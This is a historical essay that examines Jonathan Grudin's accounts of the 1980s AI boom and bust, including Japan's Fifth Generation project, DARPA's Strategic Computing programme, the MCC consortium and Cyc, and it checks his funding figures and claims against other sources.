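# Jonathan Grudin's account of the 1980s AI boom, the response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, and the bust

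## Who Jonathan Grudin is and what he saw of the 1980s

Jonathan Grudin is an American researcher in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers. He worked in the field through the 1980s, when governments and companies put large sums into artificial intelligence (AI), and he later wrote several histories that cover the decade. In *AI and HCI*, Grudin (2009) argued that alarm at a Japanese computer project revived Western funding for AI after a lean period. He argued that AI then took most of the money and press attention while research on interfaces had to compete with it, and that the boom ended when DARPA, the US military's research agency, lost patience with systems that had not arrived. He saw part of this himself from 1986 to 1989, when he worked at MCC, a research consortium that American companies set up in response to Japan.

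Grudin (2012), in *A Moving Target*, counts four disciplines under HCI: human factors (also called ergonomics), management information systems, computer science, and library and information science. His claims about the 1980s mostly concern the computer science branch, known as CHI after the professional group SIGCHI and its annual conference. CHI researchers concentrated on discretionary use, meaning use by choice, as when a traveller books a flight on a system that an airline clerk would be required to use. People with a choice give up on a program that annoys them in the first hour, so CHI studied beginners and mass-market products. Human factors specialists studied trained staff at routine work, where a second saved on each transaction adds up. The AI products of the 1980s went largely to governments, whose employees had little choice about using them.

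Grudin defines an AI winter as a recurring period in which sponsors withhold research money because earlier promises were not kept. An AI summer is a period of high funding and high public interest. AI researchers were already using the word "winter" in 1984, by analogy with nuclear winter, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a history column in Communications of the ACM. Grudin dates one winter from the mid-1970s to the early 1980s. He points to the Lighthill report of 1973, after which the British government stopped nearly all its AI funding, and to DARPA's decision to end its large speech-understanding programme in 1975.

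The column denies that this winter happened, because the AI research community grew steadily throughout the 1970s. Both accounts may be right, since a field can gain members while losing two of its big sponsors. But the disagreement matters to anyone who sees the 1980s as part of a repeating cycle. Without the winter of the 1970s, the only earlier downturn is a dip around 1960 that Grudin himself likens to a passing cold front. Neither side disputes the boom of the 1980s or the slump after it.

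### A career beside AI

Grudin earned a degree in mathematics and physics at Reed College in 1972 and then a master's in mathematics. His first job was as a programmer at Wang Laboratories, then a small electronics company near Boston. For two years he never saw the computer that ran his programs. He wrote code on paper sheets, a secretary sent them out for punching, a van took the cards to a computer centre 20 miles away, and a day later he might learn of an error in line 20. In 1975 Wang acquired a few terminals, and some programmers chose to give up paper. This is the earliest case of discretionary use he recalls from his working life.

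Grudin spent the late 1970s in psychology and AI laboratories at Stanford and MIT. In 1981 he finished a doctorate in cognitive psychology at the University of California, San Diego, under Don Norman, who became one of the best-known figures in HCI. He then took a postdoctoral post at a Medical Research Council unit in Cambridge, England (1981–83), where, he recounts on his own site, he came across one of the first HCI research groups and joined it. He and a colleague, Allan MacLean, found that users who already knew a faster interface sometimes still chose a slower one, for aesthetic and other reasons. A senior researcher who worked on modelling expert efficiency asked them not to publish the result because it would distract from the larger enterprise, but they published it anyway.

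From 1983 to 1986 he was a software engineer at Wang again, by now a large maker of minicomputers, the cabinet-sized machines that served a small office. He worked there on products for groups of users, which did badly, and saw the graphical user interface (GUI), in which people control a computer through windows, icons and a pointer instead of typed commands, succeed on the Macintosh. In Cambridge he had studied how to name typed commands, and after the Macintosh hardly anyone cared about that question. Grudin calls the thought that nobody would build on that work "depressing". His histories dwell on AI as the rival of interface research, but the setback he describes in his own research came from a better interface.

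He then led a team at MCC (1986–89), a consortium that employed HCI people on projects with a strong AI component. Afterwards he was a visiting professor at Aarhus University in Denmark (1989–91), a professor at the University of California, Irvine (1992–98), and a researcher at Microsoft until he retired in 2022. He wrote all his accounts of the AI boom at Microsoft, partly on the company's time. Over these years he was repeatedly the HCI person in an AI group, and he says he was "puzzled by the separation" between two fields that both deal with computing and intelligent behaviour. His histories are about that separation, and he treats the boom as one of the forces that kept the fields apart. He therefore writes a good deal about funding and conferences and much less about the companies that sold AI.

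Grudin had encountered AI forecasts before he held any of these jobs. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the research institute SRI in California. It quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting, within three to eight years, a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, which would then educate itself to genius level within months. Other researchers told Darrach that it would more likely take 15 years. Grudin, then a student, believed the forecast and found the article reassuring. The world had come close to nuclear war over Cuba eight years before, political leaders seemed unable to end the Cold War, and AI, as Grudin puts it, "promised a way out".

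He also acted on it. He reasoned that if humanity could survive a few more years, machines would do all the useful work, so people should do what they enjoyed. Grudin recalls that he therefore moved from physics to mathematics and from politics to literature, though the move cannot have been complete, since his degree still had physics in its name. When he encountered the promises of the 1980s, he had already changed his studies because of an earlier promise that failed. This may have made him a sharper observer of the boom, but it may equally have made him quick to see the boom as a repeat of that failure.

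### The texts, and how he knows what he says

Grudin began his historical reading at Aarhus, straight after MCC, when he searched old journals and magazines to find out why companies in different settings developed software so differently. He did not publish on the relation between AI and HCI until 2006, in "Turing Maturing", a column for the magazine *Interactions*. A passage from the column, quoted in Nova's *About AI and HCI*, attributes the gap between the fields to their funding. AI relied heavily on governments and CHI mainly on industry, so the two had different priorities and different ways of judging success. Governments can wait years for results, while companies with products to ship want them soon.

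The 2009 article expands the column for readers of the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and it contains his most direct argument about the 1980s. It follows events from Tokyo to Washington to MCC, gives sums of money and conference attendance, and includes things people told him. The 2012 handbook chapter covers all four HCI disciplines and has less than two pages on the AI boom, but it cites a published source for most of the figures and adds market forecasts for language software. It also converts prices and grants to 2012 dollars, so its sums will not match those in documents of the period. An appendix contains personal observations, which he compares to the deleted scenes on a DVD.

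Grudin then rewrote and extended the chapter as a book, *From Tool to Partner* (2017). *Want to Understand the Future of HCI?*, a review in UXPA Magazine by a practitioner with 40 years in the field, describes a 165-page history running from the nineteenth century to 2015. According to the review, the book shows AI on a "roller coaster ride" of small prototypes and outlandish expectations. The book also includes Minsky's forecast, though the reviewer dates it to 1968. An appendix covers Grudin's own path through the field.

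Grudin wrote in 2009 that history is "more about adopting a perspective" than about being right or wrong. In 2012 he added that a history may err in its details but is "never right in any final sense". He observed that few people who write about the history of computing are trained historians, and that many of them took part in the events, which yields "rich insights and questionable objectivity". He included himself in this, though he could point to an extensive literature and to hundreds of interviews and conversations.

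This is candid, but perspective accounts only for what a historian chooses to include. Whether DARPA cut a budget, and in which year, is a question of fact, and so is whether interface research did well because AI did badly. It does not help that two of the four people he thanks for comments on drafts of the 2009 article were close to him. Norman was his doctoral adviser, and Jim Hollan headed the interface programme at MCC.

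His testimony is strongest on MCC between 1986 and 1989, when he could see whom the consortium hired, what equipment they had and what became of proposals. In the early 1990s, a programme manager at the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of university science, proudly told him about an increase in money for AI research on language. He published these memories about twenty years later without supporting documents, but they concern things he was well placed to know.

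Grudin learned most of the rest from reading. He arrived at MCC four years after its founding, so even his account of its beginnings is second-hand. He quotes the 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, on Japan's plans. Feigenbaum was then campaigning for American public money for AI. Grudin relies on a history of Pentagon computing by Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill for DARPA. He cites it for a level of spending in 1988, although its subtitle says it covers 1962 to 1986.

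Grudin's best-known total is the least well supported. He says that some 150 American companies invested about $2 billion in AI in 1985. In 2012 he credited this estimate to a history of AI on a website he had consulted in 2007. In 2009 he had cited a different source for investment in the mid-1980s, a market report from the firm Ovum. The figure may well be right, but his time at MCC is not evidence for it, or for anything he reports about Tokyo and Washington.

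### Expert systems and XCON

Much of the private money in the boom went into expert systems. Grudin's histories mention the term mainly as one of the names that researchers in the 1980s preferred to "AI". An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules, collected from human specialists, to problems in one narrow field. The rules are kept separate from a general program, the inference engine, which compares the "if" part of each rule with the facts of a case and adds any conclusions to those facts, which may trigger further rules. Because the engine contains no knowledge of the subject, its builders can reuse it with rules from another field. Feigenbaum's group at Stanford removed the medical rules from Mycin, a program for diagnosing blood infections, and kept the rest as a reusable shell called Emycin.

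Filling the shell was slow work, and it created a new occupation, the "knowledge engineer," who interviewed specialists, drafted rules from their answers, loaded the rules into the engine and ran test cases. When the system got a case wrong, the engineer traced the chain of rules back to the error and asked the specialist what should change. Feigenbaum maintained, according to Communications of the ACM, that a few hundred carefully chosen rules were enough to equal a capable professional. Grudin sees knowledge engineering as a missed opportunity. It meant dealing with people, which HCI researchers knew about, but the AI researchers who took it up were interested in representation and reasoning, and they found it frustrating to get knowledge out of experts.

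XCON was the proof that expert systems could pay. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed it for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which, like Wang, was a minicomputer company near Boston. DEC had to turn each customer's requirements for a VAX, its main line of computers, into an exact configuration for the factory to build. A rule for this job might add a controller if an order included a disk drive but no controller for it. The first release of XCON had 480 rules. Almost every textbook and magazine article on expert systems repeated that XCON had eliminated a long stage of review and testing, so VAXes were delivered months sooner. DEC estimated that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

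That number is the company's own claim, and it covers two systems. By 1989, according to Communications of the ACM, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure of its internal expert systems. This does not mean that XCON lost money, because even at $200,000 each, a generous guess, those staff would have cost under $12 million a year, well below the savings DEC reported. But DEC was one of the largest computer companies and could spread the expense over many orders. Most of the firms that set up AI groups and bought expert system software could not. They had wanted a substitute for scarce and expensive specialists, but they had to hire a different kind of specialist to maintain the rules, at wages the boom had pushed up.

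## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the Western programmes that answered it

Grudin compares the effect of Japan's announcement on AI funding with that of Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, launched in 1957 (he gives the year as 1958). Japanese manufacturers had already beaten American ones in televisions and motorcycles, so a Japanese plan for intelligent computers attracted far more attention than a research proposal normally would. By 1984 the United States, Britain and the European Community all had their own large programmes. Most of Grudin's outline is sound, but some details are wrong, including his claim that DARPA ended the decade with none of the systems it had paid for.

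### The project in Tokyo

Japan presented its plan at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. Grudin calls it "Next Generation Technology", though Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, cites its proceedings under the title "Fifth Generation Computer Systems". In 1982 the Japanese government founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) for a ten-year project. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which had a reputation for engineering Japan's post-war growth, organised the work. Garvey puts the budget at $500 million.

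The planners wanted new hardware that would draw logical inferences, and AI software to run on it. They chose Prolog, a programming language developed in Europe in which a programmer writes facts and rules instead of a sequence of instructions. For example, a programmer might enter the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carl's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Prolog can then identify Carl's grandparent by searching for facts that fit the rule. Most American AI researchers used another language, Lisp.

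The Fifth Generation project was also partly about interfaces. One major goal was to find better ways of using computers in Japanese, and the plan included work on interfaces that would accept ordinary language. Grudin, however, treats the project simply as an AI effort, the one that set off a decade of rivalry between AI and interface research.

Grudin's 2009 article does not say how the Fifth Generation project ended. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reprints a New York Times report from June 1992, as the ten-year project was ending. The government had spent $400 million and missed many of its goals, and Japan's computer companies did not want the technology. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. According to the newspaper, the choices made in 1982 had looked sensible at the time, but the industry had since moved in another direction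 and the project had not changed course. The project had also trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led it, remarked that critics had called the project reckless at the start and now complained that it had failed to reach such grand goals.

### How alarm became money

Edward Feigenbaum, whose expert systems had loosely inspired the project, gave an invited address at the Tokyo conference. He praised the plan and called for more international collaboration. Garvey recounts that he then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project.

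In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck argued that knowledge was replacing material resources as the source of national wealth. Japan had few natural resources, so they believed it had to dominate the computer industry and build a new industry on knowledge. They concluded that its national AI project could only be a bid to become the world's leading industrial power, and warned that if it succeeded, the United States would become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They called for a large American project in response, which they considered essential to national defence.

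The argument is weak where it infers ICOT's intentions from Japan's needs. Garvey points out that the Fifth Generation project was the first of Japan's post-war national computing projects to centre on basic research, and that it had no plans for commercial products. He believes that Feigenbaum used the threat of Japanese AI because American sponsors no longer trusted promises about AI. Feigenbaum, who co-founded three companies in the field, certainly had an interest in the outcome. But if he simply expected the project to work, his praise in Tokyo was consistent with his alarm at home.

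In Britain, Donald Michie of Edinburgh also saw a threat to Western computing. The British government set up the Alvey programme, which restored the kind of AI funding that had disappeared after the Lighthill report. The European Community set up ESPRIT, a research programme in information technology. American companies formed MCC, and DARPA began Strategic Computing in 1983.

The fullest account of that last programme is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew its funding before it was finished, after long arguments over who would control the conclusions. Roland and Shiman trace the programme to several causes besides Japan. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted more money for the country's talented computer researchers, who he thought had been short of it since the cuts of the mid-1970s. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director,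 tied Kahn's idea to President Reagan's military build-up and to worries in Congress about Japan. Grudin is therefore right that a foreign threat helped to release the money.

### Three systems for the military

Kahn wanted to fund a broad base of research and see which uses emerged. Cooper thought Congress and the armed services would pay only for things they could picture using. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper assigned Clinton Kelly, a DARPA engineer, to outline such applications. The three applications in the title were a vehicle that would drive itself across country, a cockpit assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help commanders plan and direct operations. Grudin writes that by the end of the 1980s DARPA had none of them.

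The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the land vehicle and tested it near Denver. In the summer of 1987 a team from Hughes, another contractor, loaded its own planning software, and the vehicle drove across open country, steering around gullies, bushes and rocks on a route it had planned from a digital map and its sensors. Roland and Shiman describe this as a first for any autonomous vehicle. At the formal demonstration that November, it averaged 14 kilometres an hour on a road, four more than DARPA required. It also avoided plastic rubbish bins at speeds of up to eight kilometres an hour.

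A panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited the next day. One of them, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University, praised the engineers but complained that they spent much of their effort looking for existing techniques to get through the next demonstration. The programme's central idea was that general research on vision and reasoning would flow into the applications, but most of it never reached Denver, although some software from Carnegie Mellon did. The army also had no requirement for such a vehicle, and one officer objected that something so large, slow and white would make an easy target. DARPA stopped development after the panel's visit and cancelled the project in April 1988.

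The pilot's associate came closest to Grudin's description. In 1986 DARPA chose two teams, led by Lockheed and McDonnell. The companies paid half the costs because they hoped to win the contract for the next fighter. The teams produced some useful components, but DARPA cancelled the work before they had a complete assistant.

Grudin is wrong about battle management. In June 1986 contractors installed a prototype expert system called FRESH at the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet in Hawaii. It tracked the readiness of ships and helped to assign them to tasks. By 1987 it could do in 90 minutes what took the staff 15 hours, and the navy was using it routinely. Staff could question it in English through a program with a 5,000-word vocabulary. FRESH was one of five systems planned for the headquarters, and work on three of the others had not begun in 1987. A separate system on the aircraft carrier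 Carl Vinson could not keep up with events in real time. Even so, Roland and Shiman conclude that battle management succeeded and gave the navy two useful expert systems.

Grudin wrote that there were no such systems, but the navy had one in daily use. His verdict is fair if he means that DARPA did not get what it had advertised. Roland and Shiman, whose book is in the reading list of his 2009 article, agree that the programme never achieved machine intelligence.

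The land vehicle also had a successor, Navlab, a van that Carnegie Mellon ran from 1986 and DARPA paid for as part of the same vision research. It carried its computers and graduate students, and in early tests it moved at ten centimetres a second. A later Navlab, built on the chassis of an army utility vehicle, reached 62 miles an hour on the highway, and by 1995 there were five Navlabs. Communications of the ACM calls this work an important foundation for later developments. Grudin lists the vehicles that finished DARPA's desert race in 2005 among the notable achievements of AI, but he does not connect them to the programme he had dismissed.

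It is harder to say how much credit Strategic Computing deserves for this. It paid for the first van and for the group's early years. But the faster Navlab steered with neural networks, an approach the programme had neglected, and the next one ran on a commercial notebook computer developed without the programme's help. No Navlab of the 1990s could do everything DARPA had promised for the original vehicle.

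### A quiet ending

Grudin writes that DARPA grew unhappy as the 1980s ended and cut funding. But the first large cuts came earlier and had little to do with AI's performance. In December 1985, a new federal deficit law forced automatic spending cuts. President Reagan exempted his missile-defence programme, so other military research had to absorb more of the cuts. During 1986, Strategic Computing funding in DARPA's main computing office fell from $123.5 million to $83.4 million.

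The disappointment Grudin describes fits the next stage better. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over the office in late 1987, thought AI was possible in principle but that the field lacked the necessary ideas. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon, which would be no easier with more oarsmen. Between 1987 and 1989 the office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million to less than $31 million, although Schwartz raised the budgets for speech recognition and Navlab.

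He preferred to spend on parallel computers, which divide a calculation among many processors, an area where the programme had made real progress. DARPA gradually turned from machine intelligence to high-performance computing for scientific problems. Funding continued under the name Strategic Computing until 1993, but Roland and Shiman found that the agency never announced that it had dropped the original goal, and Congress never asked for an accounting. Garvey makes a similar complaint about all the Western programmes, writing that American computer scientists called the Fifth Generation a failure but did not judge their own side's projects by the same standard.

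### Checking the sums

Grudin wrote in 2009 that yearly funding for Strategic Computing reached $400 million in 1988, in "today's" dollars. The 2012 chapter, which converts its sums to 2012 dollars, gives the figure as "almost $400M". Prices rose by about 7 per cent between 2009 and 2012, so the later figure should be nearly $430 million. He seems to have carried the number over without converting it again.

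A larger problem is that Roland and Shiman give the 1988 allocation as $132 million, the highest the programme ever received. That is about $240 million in 2009 dollars and $255 million in 2012 dollars, so inflation does not account for the difference from Grudin's figure. Neither text explains the difference, but Grudin may have used a figure for all of DARPA's computing research, or a running total, since the programme's available funds from 1985 to 1988 total a little over $400 million.

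Grudin's total for the programme is more accurate. He says DARPA had spent $2 billion, again in 2009 dollars. Roland and Shiman obtained accounts that show $1.0 billion over eleven years, or a little under $2 billion after adjusting for inflation. But that total covers spending up to 1993, and DARPA had spent only about half of it by the end of the 1980s.

Strategic Computing paid for chip-making, parallel machines and shared equipment as well as AI research and military applications. Its AI research budget was about $20 million in 1986 and $23 million in 1987, so Grudin's $400 million is a poor measure of what AI researchers received in a year.

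Grudin puts European spending on ESPRIT and Alvey together at over $200 million a year from 1984, and in 2009 he described this as spending on AI. Garvey gives $1.5 billion over five years for ESPRIT alone, or $300 million a year, and another $500 million for Alvey. Both programmes covered much more than AI, so the figures are compatible if Grudin's is only the AI share.

The estimate of $2 billion from 150 American companies in 1985 is the hardest to check. Of the two sources Grudin has given for it, the Ovum report came out in 1985, too early to have complete figures for that year. If he converted the sum for the 2012 chapter, the original would have been less than $1 billion. The size is still believable. According to a standard textbook quoted in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.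 DARPA's Strategic Computing programme spent $68 million in 1985, so even half of Grudin's figure would be many times that amount. Grudin's account gives governments the main role in the boom, although by his own figures companies paid for most of it.

Ovum's market forecasts for speech and language products, which Grudin quotes in the 2012 chapter, show what some of those investors expected:

| Year | Forecast made in 1985 | Forecast made in 1991 | Reported revenue or sales |
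|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | | | $75 million |
| 1990 | $750 million | | |
| 1991 | | | under $90 million |
| 1995 | $2.75 billion | $490 million | |
| 2000 | | $3.6 billion | |

Under the first forecast, revenue would grow tenfold in five years. A year after the target date, sales were less than an eighth of the predicted level. Ovum then cut its forecast for 1995 by more than four-fifths, but it still expected growth of about 50 per cent a year, close to the rate in the first forecast, and so in effect postponed the boom by about five years.

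However, the comparison is a little unfair to the industry. Most of the $75 million in 1985 was grants and investors' capital rather than sales, so sales may have more than doubled by 1991. That would be good growth, though much less than the industry had promised. The figures also leave out most expert systems, so they don't cover the whole AI market.

### What the boom promised

Grudin claims that the 1980s revived the old forecast that machines would soon match human intelligence, educate themselves and leave people behind. For example, Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote of machine intelligence "faster, deeper, better than human intelligence", and in 1984 the leader of MCC's Cyc project predicted that Cyc would be able to educate itself within ten years.

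Muehlhauser concluded instead that the hype of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems that would be commercially useful in narrow fields. He had read or skimmed several histories of AI and looked up the original sources of many predictions for a foundation that wanted to know whether past hype should make it doubt new forecasts. A collection of published forecasts contained only three predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated from the growth of computing power and had little connection to the excitement over expert systems.

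Press coverage from the time partly supports Grudin. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether AI was about to achieve genuine intelligence, but most of it described how hard it was to make even simple programs work. Senior researchers were also warning against inflated expectations. In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case to a conference panel, in which Strategic Computing's vehicles did not work, the Fifth Generation project failed and AI lost its funding.

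The count of three is weaker evidence than it looks. Muehlhauser warns that the collection is not very diverse and may be biased towards forecasts that were easy to find. It also omits the prediction about Cyc and the passage from Feigenbaum and McCorduck, which give no date for human-level AI but come close enough to show that talk of it had not disappeared. In a 1983 review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum observed that leading American researchers had claimed to be close to achieving the same ambitions 25 years earlier.

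Muehlhauser also casts doubt on the forecast that Grudin uses as his model, which *Life* attributed to Marvin Minsky in 1970. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and called the quotation "made up" in a later interview. The article had other faults, such as giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. Minsky may have misremembered his own optimism, and other researchers of the period published bold predictions, but this quotation is poor evidence of what he believed.

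Muehlhauser has the stronger argument about the 1980s, and some of his evidence comes from Grudin, who noted that researchers by then put less weight on general problem solving and more on particular fields. Companies bought expert systems to configure computers or diagnose faults, and DARPA ordered three specific machines. Buyers could check within a few years whether these systems worked as promised, whereas forecasters of superhuman intelligence could always push back the date.

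## MCC and interface research during the boom

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) ran several projects for its members. Some aimed to build tools that engineers could use within a few years, while another aimed to give a computer common sense. Grudin saw at MCC how interface researchers fared when research priorities centered on AI, though much of what he writes about MCC needs correcting.

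### A consortium of competitors

William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, led the effort to found MCC in 1982. He wanted rival companies to pool their money for long-term research, and he used Japan's Fifth Generation plan to overcome their reluctance to share information. According to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete?*, ten computer and semiconductor companies started the consortium. Each paid $500,000 for shares and then subscribed separately to the research it wanted. Membership later reached about 20. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, became the first president on 21 January 1983, according to Texas State University's *Bobby Ray Inman*.

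IBM and AT&T did not join MCC. Clifford (1984), in *Dreaming Up the Future Computer*, suggested that MCC's founders may have feared them as much as Japan, since IBM's electronics revenue alone nearly equalled that of the 13 companies then in MCC. Grudin mentions only the foreign threat.

Grudin also calls MCC "AI-based", which is too narrow. Clifford described a ten-year programme on advanced computing, which included AI, and three shorter ones on chip design, software productivity and chip packaging. Texas Monthly judged the hardware work, mostly packaging, to be by far the most productive.

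Doug Lenat, who ran MCC's best-known AI project, told a meeting of expert-system pioneers that about 20 companies each paid MCC $2 million to $3 million a year, for a total of $40 million to $50 million (transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI*, 2018). Control Data's own estimate supports his total. The company expected its $14 million to give it access, over three years, to research costing $119 million, or about $40 million a year.

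The founders intended member companies to lend MCC their researchers for several years, after which the researchers would bring the results back. But companies would not part with their best people, so Inman hired about 90 per cent of the researchers from outside. Grudin recalls that many of his colleagues had joined MCC to avoid working on "Star Wars", President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Without returning staff, member companies received the results mainly as written reports, which Inman admitted people were not reading.

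Communications of the ACM describes MCC as sponsored by the US government. Lenat denies this for all but its last years, and Texas Monthly agrees that private industry paid for everything at first. Grudin argues that AI and CHI grew apart because AI depended on governments and CHI on industry. MCC fits this explanation poorly, because companies paid for its AI research, and one of them, Digital Equipment, also ran a leading interface laboratory.

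### The antitrust law

Grudin wrote in 2009 that Congress amended the antitrust laws to permit MCC's founding in 1982. That law, the *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, took effect on 11 October 1984, when MCC had already had a president for more than 20 months. The Justice Department had also given MCC informal approval, apparently in December 1982. MCC first filed for protection under the Act on 21 December 1984, according to the Federal Register's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1996).

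Competitors could already do joint research legally before the Act. The Act requires courts to judge a joint research venture by whether it is reasonable, weighing its effects on competition, rather than treat it as illegal whatever its effects, as they do price-fixing. It also reduced the damages a venture could owe. A company that breaks antitrust law normally owes three times the damage it caused, so harm of $10 million costs it $30 million. A research venture that has notified the government owes only the $10 million, plus interest and legal costs.

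The Act does not give companies immunity from antitrust suits over joint research, set a ten-year term or mention IBM. Lenat remembered it as a promise that companies would not face such suits for ten years, provided IBM was not one of the companies.

*The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* (Wright, 1986), a law journal commentary, recounts that the sponsors presented the Act as a clarification of existing law. Justice Department officials testified that legal uncertainty was discouraging joint research but could not name a venture it had stopped. MCC had gone ahead despite the uncertainty. On 27 January 1983, six days after Inman took office, the lawyer Joseph Alioto wrote to its members threatening an antitrust suit, and the founders reported that other companies were afraid to join. Inman and the founders then appeared at virtually every congressional hearing on the subject.

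MCC therefore helped bring about the law rather than resulting from it. In his 2012 chapter, Grudin writes more cautiously that the United States relaxed its antitrust laws to facilitate the cooperation. His earlier mistake is common and also appears in Texas Monthly.

### Cyc

Lenat came to MCC from Stanford in 1984 because he believed that expert systems would fail to scale up. Builders started each system without general knowledge, and the rules became harder to keep consistent as their number grew. A medical program might have hundreds of rules about infections but no rule that a car cannot catch one. Lenat proposed to write down this kind of common sense once, by hand, in a knowledge base that other programs could use. He called it Cyc, from "encyclopedia".

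He estimated that after about 2,000 person-years of work, Cyc would know enough to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. His staff kept diaries of everything they did in a day, visited shops, searched the Yellow Pages for the names of everyday objects and interviewed small children. They eventually gave up most of these methods and relied on introspection.

In 1984, Lenat forecast that Cyc would be able to educate itself by 1994. In 1989, he reported that it was on schedule and would soon set off a "vastly greater renaissance" in machine learning. Around 1994, he told Texas Monthly that Cyc would be able to read online children's books and encyclopedias in about a year.

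MCC spun Cyc off as a private company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994. The company has continued to develop and license the system, which has grown to 30 million rules, but the grand plan did not work out. According to Communications of the ACM, one reason was that nobody could build a single consistent knowledge base on that scale, a difficulty close to the one Lenat had seen in expert systems. Lenat said in 2018 that his team had solved the three or four big problems he knew about at the start and had uncovered about 136 others.

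Grudin worked at MCC when the 1989 progress report came out, but he cites Lenat's published article for it and adds no observations of his own. His account of the forecast is sound, but it is not first-hand evidence of Cyc's progress.

The column in Communications of the ACM also says that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. These figures are far too high for one project, and the column has probably credited Cyc with the resources of the entire consortium. Wright counted 260 scientists in all of MCC in the mid-1980s and put its members' total investment at $600 million, presumably spread over many years. At Lenat's figure of $40 million to $50 million a year, all of MCC's work during his ten years there would have cost $400 million to $500 million. Even if all 260 scientists had worked only on Cyc, they would have needed more than seven years to put in the 2,000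 person-years in Lenat's estimate.

### Interface researchers among AI projects

Besides Cyc, Grudin lists two parallel efforts at MCC on natural language understanding, software that interprets ordinary writing or speech. MCC also worked on intelligent advising, in which a program offers its user help or criticism. Jim Hollan, who led the Human Interface Lab, had come from the University of California, San Diego, and had published his early work on simulation and modelling in AI journals.

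The lab developed the Human Interface Tool Suite (HITS), a set of tools for building interfaces. Grudin and six co-authors introduced it in a chapter of the 1991 book *Intelligent User Interfaces*. His 2009 article includes the chapter in its reading list as a product of an "ambitious MCC effort", but does not describe the tools or his part in making them. The omission is curious because HITS is the project he could have described best from his own experience.

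The same list includes a 1990 paper by two of Hollan's researchers, Loren Terveen and David Wroblewski, on an interface for browsing and editing large knowledge bases. Their work shows how the boom could redirect interface research without ending it, since they designed the interface for people who built AI systems and presented it at an AI conference.

AI first displaced other interface work through hiring. MCC recruited many HCI researchers, including Grudin, to work on projects in Lisp. By the late 1980s the CHI conference had more papers on advising systems and on interfaces that adapt to their users. This research needed expensive workstations, and much of it came from laboratories that could give everybody one, notably MCC and Xerox PARC.

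Grudin recalls that MCC turned down some HCI proposals because they did not promise an order-of-magnitude increase in productivity, which would mean cutting an hour's work to six minutes. Better menus or clearer commands seldom do that, although saving thousands of people a little time may be worth more than an ambitious project that fails.

MCC had some reason for the rule. Its members had founded MCC for risky research with large returns, and they could make modest improvements in their own laboratories. But such a rule favours whoever is willing to promise most. Nobody could check Lenat's forecast for ten years, whereas an honest interface researcher would have had to promise a smaller improvement.

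Grudin does not say how many proposals MCC refused, what they were or whether any were his. A lack of money may also have contributed to the refusals. Inman left in 1986, the year Grudin arrived, and his successor, Grant Dove, faced impatient members and had little funding for new projects of any kind. Dove also shortened the timetables of many existing projects, which should have helped researchers who offered modest but early results.

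Outside MCC, AI researchers and the press regularly announced that people would soon communicate with computers mainly through speech and ordinary language. If so, there was little point in studying menus or pointing devices. The forecast was wrong, but a student choosing a field in 1985 could not have known that. That year, Ovum estimated that 800 company employees and 400 academics were working on language processing. Yet one of the best-known products, Intellect, which let people question a database in English, sold mainly to the government.

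Grudin's last example is the *International Journal of Man-Machine Studies*, an established outlet for interface research. In 1985 its editor, Brian Gaines, published a history of HCI that ended with the response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. The journal then turned so far towards AI that in 1989 it spun off a journal called *Knowledge Acquisition*, which it reabsorbed in 1996.

This is good evidence of where one editor thought the field was going, but weaker evidence that interface researchers had nowhere to publish. In his 2012 chapter, Grudin describes Gaines's journal as a major outlet for both human factors and AI research in the 1980s, though he tried to avoid submitting to it because he objected to the "Man" in its title. A new journal, *Human-Computer Interaction*, began in 1985.

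### Lisp machines and the end of MCC

In 1981 or 1982 (Grudin gives both dates), two companies that came out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines, Inc. (LMI), began selling workstations with processors designed to run Lisp efficiently. MCC reportedly became the leading customer of both, although Grudin does not say who reported it.

Lisp appealed to researchers because one statement could replace several in another language, so they could write prototypes quickly. MCC used it well beyond AI, and between 1985 and 1988, 70 per cent of its programs for computer-aided chip design were in Lisp. But none of the member companies adopted the language, and a new industry selling design software made the work redundant. MCC's spokesman called it the "closest thing we had to a failure".

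Other firms met the same resistance. Brian McCune, a founder of the AI company Advanced Decision Systems, recalled at the Computer History Museum meeting that no client wanted a product in Lisp, because they did not know how they would maintain it. His company rewrote its document-search program in C, a more widely used language, and the new version ran much faster.

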